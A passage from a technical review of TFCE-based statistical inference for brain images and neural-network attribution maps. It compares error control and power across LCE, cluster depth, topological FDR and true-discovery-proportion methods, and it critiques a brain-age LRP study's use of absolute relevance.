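Frossard and Renaud (2021), in *The Cluster Depth Tests*, measured the family-wise error rate for individual time points when real effects were present at other points. They simulated signals of 400 time points for two groups of ten participants, with real effects at between 1% and 60% of the points, in one or two regions. They varied the noise and the size and shape of the effects, with 4,000 runs for each combination. TFCE's error rate was generally close to 5%, but it was significantly higher in some settings and lower in others. Ordinary cluster-mass tests could have much higher error rates when their results were interpreted point by point.

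This is reassuring for time series, but it doesn't carry over to images. A region in a time series has only two ends, so its effect can leak into few neighbouring points, while a 50 by 50 block of pixels borders 200 pixels. Frossard and Renaud warn that each additional neighbour of a region increases the probability of a false discovery. They also started the TFCE sum from a fairly high threshold, the value that noise exceeds 5% of the time at a single point. Most points without an effect therefore scored zero, however close they were to a real effect.

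Their own remedy, the cluster depth test, compares the first point of each real cluster with the first points of clusters in permuted data, the second point with the second points, and so on. It then repeats this from the other end of the cluster and keeps the larger p-value. For large samples whose noise has the same statistical properties throughout, this gives strong control as long as each cluster contains at most one block of real effects. In the worst case they simulated, two blocks separated by a single point without an effect, the error rate rose above 5% but never above 10%.

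In an experiment with 15 participants, the cluster depth test found an effect at one EEG sensor between 127 and 248 milliseconds after an image appeared. TFCE gave significant p-values over nearly the same interval, from 130 to 249 milliseconds, but without the guarantee. The cluster depth test requires sites arranged in a line, so that every cluster has a beginning and an end. *Preserving Harmonic Structure in FPVS‐Oddball* rejects it for spatial data for this reason, and it would not work on an image's attribution map either.

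### Testing a region with everything else removed

Davenport and colleagues' solution, Localized Cluster Enhancement (LCE), keeps the TFCE score but removes outside help. To test a region *R*, the analyst sets all data outside *R* to zero and recomputes the TFCE scores. The p-value is

LCE(*R*) = the share of flips in which the largest score in the whole flipped map is at least as high as the largest score in *R* alone

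If the share is 0.05 or less, the analyst may conclude that at least one site in *R* has an effect. This is equivalent to comparing the largest score in *R* alone with the limit from the original TFCE test, so LCE needs no further permutations.

The guarantee covers every possible region at once, including regions that the analyst picks after looking at the map. To see why, imagine removing all sites with effects and keeping only the rest:

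1. The remaining map is pure noise. If sign flips do not change the joint distribution of the data at these sites, the largest score exceeds the 5% limit from the map's own flips at most 5% of the time.
2. The limit from the whole map is at least as high, because adding sites can enlarge clusters but never shrink them.
3. For the same reason, no smaller region inside the noise map can have a higher maximum than the noise map itself.

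A false claim about any region therefore requires the whole noise map to exceed the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A region of 16 sites, all with a t-value of 4, might have a neighbour with no effect and a t-value of 2.9. If the significance limit is 30, the neighbour is significant under ordinary TFCE because it scores √17 × 2.9³ ÷ 3 = 33.5. Under LCE, the neighbour tested alone scores 8.1 and is not significant. The 17 sites tested together have a maximum score of 86.3 and are significant, which supports the true claim that at least one of them has an effect.

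LCE can certify a single site only if its t-value exceeds the cube root of three times the limit. For a limit of 30 this is 4.48, the same height that an isolated site needs, so neighbours can help to certify a region but not a single site within it. Davenport and colleagues say that the required height can be very high in practice when the lowest cut, *h*₀, is zero.

LCE also clarifies what an ordinary TFCE result guarantees. Each significant cluster has a support, which is the whole connected set of sites above *h*₀ that contains it. Davenport and colleagues prove that, with a family-wise error rate of 5%, every such support contains at least one site with an effect. With *h*₀ = 0, the support can be very large. In a large image of independent noise with 8 neighbours per pixel, about half the pixels are above zero and most of these connect into one cluster. The guarantee is then little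 more than that there is an effect somewhere in the image. For LCE, Davenport and colleagues recommend *h*₀ = 3.1, the usual cluster-forming threshold in brain imaging, which gives smaller supports but means choosing a threshold again.

Smith and Nichols partly address the same problem by raising *h*₀ to trace a significant site to the area that supports it. For the neighbour at 2.9, *h*₀ can rise to about 1.37, where the cluster still contains all 17 sites. The trace correctly shows that the result depends on the region and not on the site alone.

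LCE gives this traced area a guarantee it originally lacked. When everything outside the area is set to zero, the site keeps all the score it had above the raised cut and gains more from below it, so the area passes the LCE test. The analyst can claim that at least one of the 17 sites has an effect, but cannot say which one.

### Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to TFCE scores

An analyst who can accept some false positives might apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to uncorrected TFCE p-values. Each site's p-value is the share of flips in which that site's own TFCE score is at least as high as in the real map. The procedure ranks these p-values and selects sites at an FDR of 5%.

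The difficulty is that flipping removes the consistent signal from the whole map, not only from the site being tested. A low p-value therefore means that the site's score would be surprising if neither the site nor anything near it had an effect, but it does not test whether the site itself has one. Keller points out more generally that without subset pivotality, a site's p-value is ill-defined because it depends on which other sites are assumed to have effects.

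A simplified calculation shows roughly how large the bias is. Suppose a site without an effect borders an active region of 16 sites, while in the flipped maps it always belongs to a cluster of four. With *E* = 0.5, a flipped t-value has to be 1.27 times as high as the real one to give the same score, so the p-value is below 0.05 whenever the real t-value exceeds about 1.29. With normally distributed noise, this happens 9.8% of the time instead of 5%. Beside a region of 2,500 sites, the false positive rate is 29%. With *E* = 1, the two rates are 15% and 42%.

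The Benjamini–Hochberg proof requires p-values at sites without effects to fall below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, and likewise for every other threshold. Leaking breaks this condition near real effects, so the FDR can exceed its nominal level. The excess depends on the size and shape of the active regions. A 4 by 4 block has 16 pixels and borders another 16 just outside its edges, while a 50 by 50 block has 2,500 pixels and borders only 200. Small or thin regions therefore have many more neighboring pixels that could become false discoveries, relative to their size.

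No published simulation appears to have measured the FDR of this combination. Frossard and Renaud's results are the closest evidence, but they concern family-wise error in one dimension. Until someone measures how far the FDR exceeds its nominal level, the actual error rate of a TFCE map reported at "5% FDR" is unknown. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid for ordinary site-wise t-values under the usual conditions on dependence.

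Even then, the guarantee applies only to the reported set as a whole. In one of Keller's brain maps, an FDR of 5% meant that about 118 of the reported voxels were expected to be false positives, with no way to tell which.

### Counting peaks or clusters instead of sites

The share of false sites can also mislead a reader who interprets the map as a list of regions. Suppose an analyst reports one real region of 95 sites and five false regions of one site each. Only 5% of the reported sites are false, but five of the six regions are.

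*Topological FDR for neuroimaging* addresses this by treating each peak or cluster as one discovery, so a large real region counts once, however many sites it contains. The analyst sets a threshold, computes a p-value for each peak's height or each cluster's size, and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to these p-values instead of the site-wise ones.

In the paper's simulations, which had between 2 and 64 real activations, FDR control over peaks placed its discoveries almost as accurately as family-wise control over peaks, which placed 95% of its discoveries within one smoothing width of a real peak. FDR control over clusters was less accurate, though its accuracy improved as the threshold rose, and FDR control over voxels was the least accurate. Sensitivity followed the reverse order, with voxels producing the most discoveries and peaks the fewest.

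These tests use the height of a peak or the extent of a cluster, not TFCE scores. TFCE keeps the local maxima in the same places, but a peak's score also includes a contribution from any cluster it shares with another peak at a lower threshold. A real effect can therefore raise the score of a nearby peak that is pure noise. Extending these tests to TFCE peaks would first require p-values that exclude this contribution.

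### Lower bounds on the share of real effects

A significant cluster contains at least one site with an effect, but the test does not show how many sites have an effect or which ones they are. The larger the cluster, the less a significant result narrows down where the effect is. Andreella, Vesely and colleagues (2024) describe this problem, which brain-imaging researchers call the spatial specificity paradox, in *Selective inference for fMRI cluster-wise analysis, issues, and recommendations*. For example, knowing that at least one pixel has an effect is informative in a cluster of 20 pixels but hardly so in a cluster of 20,000. Running a new test inside the cluster on the same data produces too many false positives, because the analyst chose the cluster for its high values.

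A more informative result is a lower bound on the true discovery proportion, the share of sites in a region that really have an effect. Closed testing can provide one. It tests every possible set of sites for the hypothesis that none of them has an effect, and it rejects a set only if the tests also reject every larger set that contains it. *Cluster extent inference revisited* (2022) gives the resulting bound for a region *V*:

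*a*(*V*) = the smallest number of sites left in *V* after taking away a subset *W* that closed testing does not reject

Suppose a region has three sites, and closed testing rejects the full set and all three pairs but none of the single sites. The largest subset it does not reject has one site, so at least two of the three sites have effects, although the analyst cannot tell which. The true discovery proportion is therefore at least 2/3. Such bounds are correct for all regions simultaneously with probability of at least 95%, so an analyst can search the map, choose a region and then narrow it down repeatedly.

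Goeman, Hemerik and Solari (2019) proved in *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* that any method with this kind of guarantee is either equivalent to closed testing or inferior to some version of it. Even 20 sites have more than a million subsets, so useful methods need a shortcut that avoids testing each one.

All-Resolution Inference (ARI), which Rosenblatt and colleagues introduced for brain imaging in 2018, has one. It compares the sorted p-values with a rising series of critical values, ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and so on. For a region *S*, the number of sites with effects is at least

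the maximum over *u* of: 1 − *u* + (the number of sites in *S* with a p-value of at most ℓ*ᵤ*)

where *u* runs from 1 to the number of sites in *S*. Take the five p-values from the earlier Benjamini–Hochberg example, 0.004, 0.019, 0.032, 0.038 and 0.410, and use that procedure's limits, 0.01 to 0.05, as the critical values. For *u* = 1, one p-value is small enough, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For *u* = 4, four are small enough, which gives 1 − 4 + 4 = 1. No other *u* does better, so at least one of the five sites has an effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports four of the same five. Its guarantee concerns the expected share of errors over many studies, while the bound applies with 95% confidence to this study and to any region in it.

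ARI's critical values are valid only under a form of positive dependence between sites, according to *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020). They also tend to be too conservative when neighbouring sites are strongly correlated. Permutation avoids both problems. The analyst computes the sorted p-values for each sign flip, then raises the critical values as far as possible while keeping at least 95% of these series entirely above them.

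The permutation methods differ mainly in the shape of their series of critical values. SansSouci uses critical values that rise in equal steps from the first p-value. The method pARI starts the rise after skipping a fixed number of p-values, normally 27. Notip, by Blain, Thirion and Neuvial, learns the shape from permutations of a separate dataset and by default ignores p-values beyond the 1,000th.

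Blain and colleagues found that Notip almost always outperformed pARI, but they set pARI's number of skipped p-values to zero. Andreella and colleagues repeated the comparison with the recommended value of 27, and pARI found larger regions in most cases. They developed pARI, so their comparison is not independent, but they used the same 36 pairs of brain-imaging conditions and the same measure of performance. For one pair, they also computed bounds for nine clusters. In the largest, SansSouci certified at least 46% of the voxels, Notip 66% and pARI 76%. In the smallest, the figures were 30%, 30% and 29%.

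The choice matters for attribution maps because pARI with the recommended setting always gives a lower bound of zero for regions of 27 sites or fewer, such as a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. An analyst interested in small regions should skip fewer p-values, and must choose how many before seeing the data.

### Which remedies work with TFCE

Closed testing can use any test of the hypothesis that no site in a set has an effect. According to *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (2021), it does not require adjusting the significance level. LCE applies closed testing to TFCE, and the general closed testing formula could also turn LCE's regional tests into counts of sites with an effect.

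Suppose a 4 by 4 block of sites all have height 4, and the limit is 30. A single site scores 21.3 and fails, while two touching sites score 30.2 each and pass. The largest subset that fails therefore contains no two neighbours. With 4 neighbours per site, it is the eight sites of one colour on a chessboard, so at least 16 − 8 = 8 sites have effects. With 8 neighbours per site, the largest such subset has four sites, and the bound rises to 12. On a full map, the same calculation would require searching a vast number of subsets unless someone finds a shortcut.

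| Method | What the analyst can claim | Valid for regions chosen after seeing the map? | Uses TFCE scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFCE with the maximum-statistic correction | At least one effect in the support of each significant cluster | No | Yes |
| LCE | At least one effect in the region | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster depth test | When an effect starts and ends in a series | No | No |
| Topological FDR | A limited expected share of false peaks or clusters | No | No |
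| ARI | A minimum share of sites with effects | Yes | No |
| SansSouci, pARI and Notip | A minimum share of sites with effects | Yes | No |

Using TFCE p-values in the formula for ARI or its permutation versions would not be safe. The formula requires the p-values at sites without effects to stay above the critical values in 95% of studies, and leaking makes those p-values too small.

An analyst can still use TFCE to choose the region. After running TFCE on a set of attribution maps, the analyst can take a significant cluster and calculate its lower bound from the ordinary t-values of the same maps. The bound is valid for any region, including one chosen using the same data. If the bound is 60%, the analyst can report with 95% confidence that at least 60% of the pixels in the cluster have a positive average attribution. If it is close to zero, the cluster may still contain a real effect,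 but the site-wise evidence doesn't show that the effect fills much of it.

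## How the method performs in simulations and on brain data

A guaranteed limit on how often a method errs doesn't show how much real signal it finds. Most of the evidence about how much it finds comes from brain imaging. In a simulation, researchers add noise to a signal they drew, so they can count hits and mistakes exactly. Real brain scans have realistic noise, but nobody knows for certain where the true effects are.

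### The original simulations

Smith and Nichols created seven three-dimensional signals. Four were compact: two small spheres that just touched, the same spheres further apart, a hollow cube with a dot at its centre, and three smooth blobs. The other three were extended: several long thin rectangles, a long thin cross, and an activation pattern from a real brain scan. They gave each signal a peak height of 1, 2 or 5 and made 1,000 copies with added random noise that had a standard deviation of 1. The peak height divided by this standard deviation is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. It corresponds to the t-value at the strongest point of a statistic map, so a ratio of 1 is a very faint signal.

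Smith and Nichols compared TFCE with three other methods. They applied two of these to smoothed images: voxel-wise thresholding, which tests each voxel by its own value, and ordinary cluster inference based on size. The third, a wavelet method, splits the image into patterns of different scales and suppresses those that look like noise. For each method, they used the noise-only images to find the threshold for every family-wise error rate up to 5%. They then measured the average share of signal voxels that the method found at those thresholds.

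At a ratio of 5, almost every method worked well. At 2, TFCE performed best overall, and cluster thresholding with a cut of 2.5 was nearly as good. Voxel-wise thresholding found less of the extended signals. At 1, TFCE was on average only slightly better than the same cluster method. Their averages were similar on the three blobs, but the cluster method was less stable and found nothing in about a quarter of the noisy copies. The wavelet method did so badly that Smith and Nichols left it out of their graphs.

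Another cluster method, which used heavy smoothing and a threshold of only 1, beat TFCE on all three extended signals at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Those settings suit broad, faint signals, but the method did poorly on compact signals at every noise level. An analyst who knows beforehand that an effect is broad and faint can therefore do better than TFCE. TFCE's advantage is that a single setting works reasonably well on all seven shapes.

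Several features of the design favoured TFCE or made the task easier than it would be in practice:

- **Tuning.** Smith and Nichols chose each method's best settings on the same signals they used for the comparison. They tried 300 combinations of exponents, smoothing and neighbour definitions for TFCE, 48 settings for cluster thresholding and 6 for voxel-wise thresholding. TFCE's narrow lead at a ratio of 1 may partly reflect this.
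- **Smoothing.** The best TFCE setting included smoothing with a standard deviation of 1.5 voxels, so the results describe smoothing followed by TFCE. In a separate illustration with faint signals, this combination separated signal from noise considerably better than either step alone.
- **Noise.** The noise was independent from voxel to voxel before smoothing. Smith and Nichols list this as a limitation, because the best amount of smoothing may depend on how smooth the noise already is.
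- **Clear edges.** No signal voxel had a value close to zero. In the pattern from the brain scan, the weakest signal voxel had 40% of the maximum height. Earlier versions with fading edges had made the results too variable.

In the second comparison, which also counted false voxels around the signal, TFCE again did best in nearly all cases. Voxel-wise thresholding did nearly as well on the three blobs but was considerably worse on the brain pattern.

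### Twenty-five patients and twenty-five controls

Smith and Nichols also reanalysed brain scans of 25 adolescents with schizophrenia and 25 healthy adolescents of similar age and sex. They looked for places where the patients had less grey matter, using the settings that had done best in the simulations.

Voxel-wise thresholding found almost nothing. Cluster thresholding found a difference around the hearing areas on both sides of the brain, with a corrected p-value of 0.04. TFCE found the same areas with p-values below 0.01, along with the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movement, and a few smaller regions. It also showed two distinct peaks where cluster thresholding showed one large cluster.

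An earlier cluster analysis of the same scans also found the supplementary motor area, but it used slightly more smoothing and a threshold of 1.7, which the researchers had chosen because they expected subtle, diffuse differences. TFCE found the area with default settings, which is a practical advantage. However, the example can't show that the additional regions are correct, because there is no independent record of where these patients' brains differ.

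### False positives when there is nothing to find

One way to count false positives is to analyze scans of people at rest. They did no task, so any task-related activity that an analysis reports should be false. Eklund and colleagues argued in 2016 that common correction methods can produce too many false positives because they rely on doubtful assumptions about noise and smoothness, according to *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* (Han, Glenn and Dawson, 2019). Slotnick objected that resting scans contain real brain activity, and Eklund's group defended using them. Eklund's criticism applies mainly to methods that calculate p-values from formulas. TFCE with permutation avoids those formulas, but this alone does not prove that a particular program has the right error rate.

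Pernet, Latinus and colleagues (2015), in *Cluster-based computational methods for mass univariate analyses of event-related brain potentials/fields*, measured the error rate of TFCE in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. They used data from ten people, each with over 1,000 trials recorded at 128 electrodes and 201 time points, or 25,728 tests per map. For each person, they drew 200 trials at random, split them into two arbitrary conditions, and repeated this 1,000 times, so any difference the test detected between the conditions was a false positive. Of the designs described here, this one is the closest to passing many inputs through one network, because it uses many trials from one brain.

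To get p-values, they used a bootstrap, which draws trials at random with replacement, instead of a permutation test. They aimed for a family-wise error rate of 5%:

| Method | *E* | *H* | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster mass | – | – | 4.6% |
| TFCE | 0.5 | 1 | 4.9% |
| TFCE (default) | 0.5 | 2 | 4.8% |
| TFCE | 1 | 1 | 4.6% |
| TFCE | 1 | 2 | 4.4% |

The error rates with *E* = 1 were significantly below 5%. Pernet and colleagues suggest that large clusters that arise by chance at low cuts raise the significance limit too far, and they recommend keeping *E* below 1. This is a weak argument against *E* = 1 on flat images, because the shortfall is small and makes the test conservative. The shortfall may also come from the bootstrap, since a permutation test should keep the rate near 5% whatever the exponents. Mensen and Khatami tested TFCE on EEG with permutation in 2013 and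 got their best balance between missed effects and false positives with *E* = 1, though Pernet and colleagues note that they did not measure the family-wise error rate over the whole map.

In the same study, cluster tests with fewer than about 600 resamples generally produced too many false positives. False positive rates settled by about 800 resamples, and FSL's default number of permutations is well above 800.

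Bansal and Peterson (2023), in *Geometry‐derived statistical significance*, found higher error rates for TFCE. They simulated 250 studies, each with 50 people whose images held a million voxels of pure noise, and tested whether the voxel values were related to the people's randomly chosen ages. When they smoothed the images with filters 4, 7 and 10 voxels wide, TFCE reported at least one false voxel in 7.6%, 7.2% and 9.6% of the studies. (They write that the rate was below 6%, but their own table lists these figures.)

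If a method's true rate is 5%, the rate measured over 250 studies will usually fall between about 2.3% and 7.7%, so only the last figure is clearly too high. Permuting the ages should have kept the rate at 5%, because the images had no relation to them. The excess is therefore more likely to come from the software or from chance than from the TFCE formula. The errors also covered few voxels, averaging between 16 and 151 out of a million.

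Results for probabilistic TFCE, which replaces permutation with formulas, conflict far more. In Bansal and Peterson's simulations, it reported false-positive voxels in all 250 studies. Yin and colleagues simulated 200 studies of pure noise with similar smoothness and found no false positives with either their own version of probabilistic TFCE or their hybrid. The two teams set their significance limits differently, which may explain the difference. Either way, the method's error rate depends heavily on how the analyst applies it.

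### How much signal TFCE finds

Bansal and Peterson also added weak signals to small spheres. In three settings with low statistical power, TFCE found 0%, 0% and 5% of the signal voxels, while their own method, geometry-derived statistical significance, found 5%, 13% and 39%. However, their method was much more lenient than TFCE and had reported false voxels in 81% to 99% of the pure-noise studies. When the signal was strong, both methods found every signal voxel.

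A similar pattern appeared in real scans that measured how blood flow in the brain changes with age. With 20 people, TFCE marked only a small region. With 64 or more, most of the methods, including TFCE, marked similarly large regions, so the choice of method matters most in small studies.

Han and colleagues compared TFCE with other correction methods on two real datasets, one of 16 people judging moral dilemmas and one of 15 people doing a memory task. The number of voxels that each method reported was very different:

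| Method | Moral dilemmas | Memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel-wise permutation | 860 | 820 |
| Cluster permutation | 14,945 | 15,291 |
| TFCE | 32,272 | 20,403 |

They then added spatially smooth noise, as strong as the average effect, to the images and reran each analysis, ten times per dataset. Their "false alarm rate" was the share of voxels in the new result that were absent from the original result, and their "hit rate" was the share of voxels in the original result that the new analysis found again. TFCE had the lowest false alarm rate in both datasets. Its hit rate was about the same as that of the cluster methods and higher than that of voxel-wise permutation.

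These rates measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a voxel that TFCE wrongly reports both times counts as a hit. The measure also favours methods that report large areas, because they leave fewer voxels that could become new "false alarms". Han and colleagues caution that their results show reliability but do not establish that TFCE is the most valid method.

Very large datasets allow a better test of power. Noble, Mejia and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 40, 80 or 120 people from a large dataset, ran several methods on each group, and counted how often each method found the effects present in the full dataset (*Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, 2022). According to Cravo and colleagues, this study and an earlier one by the same team showed that TFCE is more powerful than testing cluster size.

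Cravo, Fischbach and colleagues (2026), in *PRISME*, closely reproduced the 2022 results and applied the approach to 40 further comparisons from a large study of adolescents. Power was highest for sex differences in resting-state connections between brain regions. With 200 people, TFCE detected more than 80% of these effects on average, which meets the usual standard for adequate power. Cluster-size testing and individual tests with family-wise correction did not reach 80%. Average power was lower in their analyses of individual voxels.

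The PRISME analysis counts a site as a true effect if its t-value in the full dataset isn't exactly zero, which is the case for almost every site. If TFCE marks a site only because it borders a strong effect, the analysis still counts that site as correct as long as the direction matches. The analysis therefore measures how often TFCE reports sites, but not how many it reports because of their neighbours.

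Cravo and colleagues used the same approach to test the step size in the TFCE sum. Steps from 0.01 to 0.25 gave nearly the same power, so the usual step of 0.1 is small enough. They used exponents of *E* = 0.4 and *H* = 3 instead of the defaults for connections between brain regions. Baggio and colleagues had earlier tried 260 combinations of exponents on this kind of data. A new kind of data may therefore need its own search for exponents.

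### When smoothness varies across the map

A map's smoothness is how closely the noise at neighbouring sites agrees. Statisticians call smoothness non-stationary when it varies across the map. In brain images, it varies because scanner quality differs across the image and people's anatomy differs more in some places than in others. Smoother areas form larger clusters by chance, which raises their TFCE scores.

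The sign-flipping test still controls the family-wise error rate, because the flipped maps have the same smooth and rough areas as the real one, but it is less sensitive in the rough areas. Suppose that in 5% of flips the highest score is above 40 in the smooth half of a map and above 20 in the rough half. The limit for the whole map is then about 40, so the test misses a real effect that scores 30 in the rough half, even though noise rarely scores that high there. Nearly all false positives will be in the smooth half.

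*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, which presents a relative of TFCE for nerve-fibre data, explains that TFCE should be less affected than a test of cluster size alone because it combines size with height. The paper also suggests resampling to correct the problem. TFCE's protection depends partly on the exponent *E*. If chance clusters are four times as large in one area as in another, each slice of the TFCE sum is twice as large in the first area with *E* = 0.5, but four times as large with *E* = 1. An analyst who uses *E* = 1 on a flat image therefore loses some of this protection.

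Salimi-Khorshidi, Smith and Nichols published a correction in 2011 that goes through the permutations twice. The first pass averages the nonzero TFCE scores at each site across the permuted maps to estimate how high scores tend to be there by chance. The second pass divides each site's score by its average, in the real map and in every permuted map.

In the example above, suppose the average chance score is 4 in the smooth half and 2 in the rough half. Dividing by these averages turns the limits of 40 and 20 both into 10, so noise is now equally likely to produce a high score in either half. The limit for the whole map is slightly above 10, because either half can now produce the maximum. The real effect's score of 30 becomes 15, so the test detects it.

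The group checked the correction on simulated noise and on real brain data without effects. If the risk of a false positive is the same everywhere, the average of −log₁₀(*p*) should be about 0.43 at every site. For cluster-size tests, the risk varied substantially across the map, and the correction reduced this variation but did not remove it. For TFCE, the risk was fairly even without correction, and the group concluded that TFCE does not necessarily need it. However, in their simulated maps with uneven smoothness, the smoothest layer was only twice as smooth as the roughest. A map with greater differences in smoothness, such as one with fine detail on an object and a nearly uniform background, might still need the correction.

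### The conditions behind the good results

TFCE's good results come from data in which a given position corresponds to the same thing in every image. In the simulations, the signal was in exactly the same place each time. In the brain studies, researchers first warped each person's scan to fit a standard brain, a step called registration. Smith and Nichols warn that a voxel-wise analysis "cannot hope to find" an effect that is poorly aligned across people.

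Misalignment between images can greatly reduce the t-values that TFCE starts from. Suppose there are 25 images and an effect as large as the standard deviation of the noise. If the effect covers a given site in every image, the expected t-value there is about 5. If the effect moves around and covers the site in only one image out of five, the expected t-value is about 0.9. TFCE can't recover the lost signal by adding support from neighbouring sites, because their t-values have fallen too. Smoothing each image before the test helps if the shifts are small, but Smith and Nichols did not test how much smoothing misaligned images need.

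The images were also independent. Each simulated image had its own noise, and most of the brain studies used one map per person. Pernet and colleagues used many trials from each person but drew and shuffled them at random, which removed any systematic link between a trial's place in the recording and its condition. None of these studies shows how TFCE behaves when some images are near-copies of others.

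TFCE's advantage over voxel-wise thresholding was greatest when the signal covered many neighbouring voxels, and much smaller when it was compact. The good results therefore depend on the signal extending across adjacent voxels, which it does in brain images partly because scanning and processing blur them.

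## Tests of relevance maps across many inputs, and the null hypotheses behind them

Brain scans are convenient for testing TFCE on a neural network's attribution maps because software can warp the maps to a standard brain as easily as it warps the scans. *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Multi-modal Neuroimaging* (Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues, 2021; published in *NeuroImage* in 2022) applied TFCE to maps from networks that estimate a person's age. The study is the closest precedent for the method, but one of its tests has a flaw that would be easy to repeat when applying TFCE to other attribution maps.

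### Estimating age from brain scans

Hofmann and colleagues used scans of 2,016 adults aged 18 to 82 from the Leipzig area. They used three kinds of MRI: T1 images, which show anatomy; FLAIR images, which show white matter damage; and SWI images, which show iron deposits and small bleeds. For each kind, they trained ten 3D convolutional networks independently on the same data and combined their age estimates. The version they used for the maps was off by 3.9 years on average.

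They explained the estimates with LRP, which divides a network's output among the voxels. They set the output's starting value to the sample's mean age of 57 years. Positive relevance is therefore evidence that a person is older than average, and negative relevance that they are younger.

They then averaged the maps from the networks, warped them to a standard brain and ran FSL's randomise program with 5,000 permutations and TFCE. The maps came from people outside the training set, about half of whom were in the validation set that the team had used to monitor training.

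| Comparison | People | Significant areas |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, against zero | 402 (T1 and FLAIR), 314 (SWI) | Nearly the whole brain, for all three kinds of scan |
| Aged 60 or over, against 40 or under | 243 and 61 | T1: ventricles, corpus callosum and others. FLAIR: cerebellum, caudate and others. SWI: frontal and occipital poles, putamen and others |
| Prediction error at ages 50 and over, allowing for true age | 134 | T1: frontal pole, brain stem and others. FLAIR: mainly areas at the back of the brain. SWI: areas at the front and back |
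| Type 2 diabetes, against healthy people, ages 50 to 75 | 29 and 217 | T1: motor and sensory cortex, corpus callosum, cingulum. FLAIR and SWI: none |

The preprint gives the significance level for the comparison of old and young as 0.5, probably a misprint for the 0.05 used elsewhere. The prediction-error test included fewer people than the older group in the row above it, so it probably used only the test set.

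### Why absolute relevance breaks the sign-flipping test

In the test that included everyone, Hofmann and colleagues used absolute relevance. Absolute values are never negative, so their average is above zero at any voxel where even one person has nonzero relevance. The sign-flipping test compares this average with averages of randomly flipped maps, which fall on both sides of zero. The real average will exceed them almost everywhere, whether or not the relevance is meaningful.

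If relevance is pure noise with a standard normal distribution, its absolute value has a mean of √(2/π), or 0.80, and a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π), or 0.60. The t-value is the ratio of the two, 1.32, times √*N*, so a hundred maps of pure noise would give a t-value of about 13 at every site.

The next table compares the study's highest t-values with those that noise would produce at a typical voxel. The last column uses the Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution and may better match real relevance maps.

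| Scan | People | Highest t-value reported | Expected from normal noise | Expected from Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 402 | 23.6 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
| FLAIR | 402 | 25.8 | 26.5 | 20.0 |
| SWI | 314 | 16.1 | 23.5 | 17.7 |

The maps may well contain real information, but t-values of this size can't distinguish it from noise. They also can't show which areas matter most, because if every person's relevance at a voxel were 100 times larger, the mean and standard deviation would both grow by that factor and the t-value wouldn't change. A high t-value here means that relevance is similar from person to person, even if it is tiny. The test therefore doesn't support Hofmann and colleagues' description of the areas with the highest t-values as those that dominate the estimates.

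Hofmann and colleagues had a sensible reason for removing the signs. Large ventricles suggest old age and small ones suggest youth, so a network that relies on ventricles will give them positive relevance in some people and negative relevance in others. The signed average could be close to zero even though the network relies on them. They reasoned that the network used information wherever relevance was non-zero and ignored areas where it was zero. But a voxel inside the brain rarely has a relevance of exactly zero in everyone, so the test may do little more than separate the brain from the black background.

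Separate evidence gives some support to their conclusion that the networks use information from the whole brain. They also trained ensembles of networks on only the cortex, only the structures beneath it, or only the cerebellum. The average error in predicted age ranged from 3.9 to 7.2 years, depending on the region and the kind of scan. This suggests that all three regions contain information about age, but not that nearly every voxel does.

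A better test would compare a voxel's absolute relevance with a baseline other than zero, such as the average absolute relevance in the same person's brain. The difference can be negative, so zero is a meaningful null value for it. The same study made a similar comparison for white-matter lesions, though with signed relevance and without TFCE. In 654 people with more than 30 lesion voxels, the average relevance per voxel was clearly higher in the lesions than in the brain as a whole.

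### Signed values can also violate the symmetry assumption

Keeping the signs removes the main problem, but sign-flipping also requires the noise to be symmetric around zero. Attributions can be very lopsided if a network has a feature that appears in only a few inputs.

Suppose a pixel has an attribution of +1 in 95% of pictures and −19 in the other 5%, so its true mean is zero. A sample of 20 pictures has a 36% chance of missing the rare value entirely. All 20 attributions are then +1, and the sign-flipping test gives a p-value of about one in a million. The test's false positive rate is therefore 36% instead of the nominal 5%. With 400 pictures the rate falls to roughly 6%, because the rare value almost always appears about as often as it should. Large samples therefore protect well against errors from lopsided attributions, but the error from using absolute values gets worse as the sample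 grows.

### What the group comparisons can show

The comparisons of old with young people and of diabetic with healthy people used signed relevance. For these, the program shuffles the group labels instead of flipping signs, so the test doesn't require symmetry around zero. Any bias that affects both groups equally cancels out.

Paired differences are another good design. The archive entry *Difference relevance maps of T1-FLAIR* (SiMHof, 2022), from the same project, describes subtracting each person's FLAIR map from their T1 map and testing the differences against zero. If the two kinds of map had the same distribution, swapping them would only reverse the sign of the difference, so sign-flipping is justified even for absolute relevance.

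Shuffling labels assumes that the groups are equally variable if there is no effect. This matters most when one group is small. Suppose relevance at a single voxel has the same mean in the 29 diabetic and 217 healthy people, but twice the variance in the diabetic group. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then produce a false positive at that voxel about 10% of the time.

LRP itself creates another difficulty, because the relevance in a map adds up to roughly the predicted age minus the mean age. If the network predicts an average age of 68 for the older group and 32 for the younger group, their average total relevance must differ by about 36 years. An analyst who knows that the network can predict age therefore already knows that the groups' maps differ somewhere. The same applies to prediction error. Among people of the same true age, an extra year of error is an extra year of predicted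 age, and so adds about one unit of total relevance.

The only open question in these two comparisons is where the difference lies, and ordinary TFCE doesn't guarantee that it locates the difference correctly, because it has only weak control of the family-wise error rate. The diabetes comparison is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't require diabetic people to have higher predicted ages. It also has the fewest significant areas.

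A group difference in attributions can come from the images alone. Suppose a voxel near the ventricles has an average brightness of 100 in young people and 60 in old people. If a one-layer network with random weights has a weight of 0.01 at that voxel, gradient times input gives average attributions of 1.0 and 0.6. With enough people this difference is significant, although the network has learned nothing. Larger ventricles in old people could produce a similar result in an untrained deep network.

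### Testing regions instead of voxels

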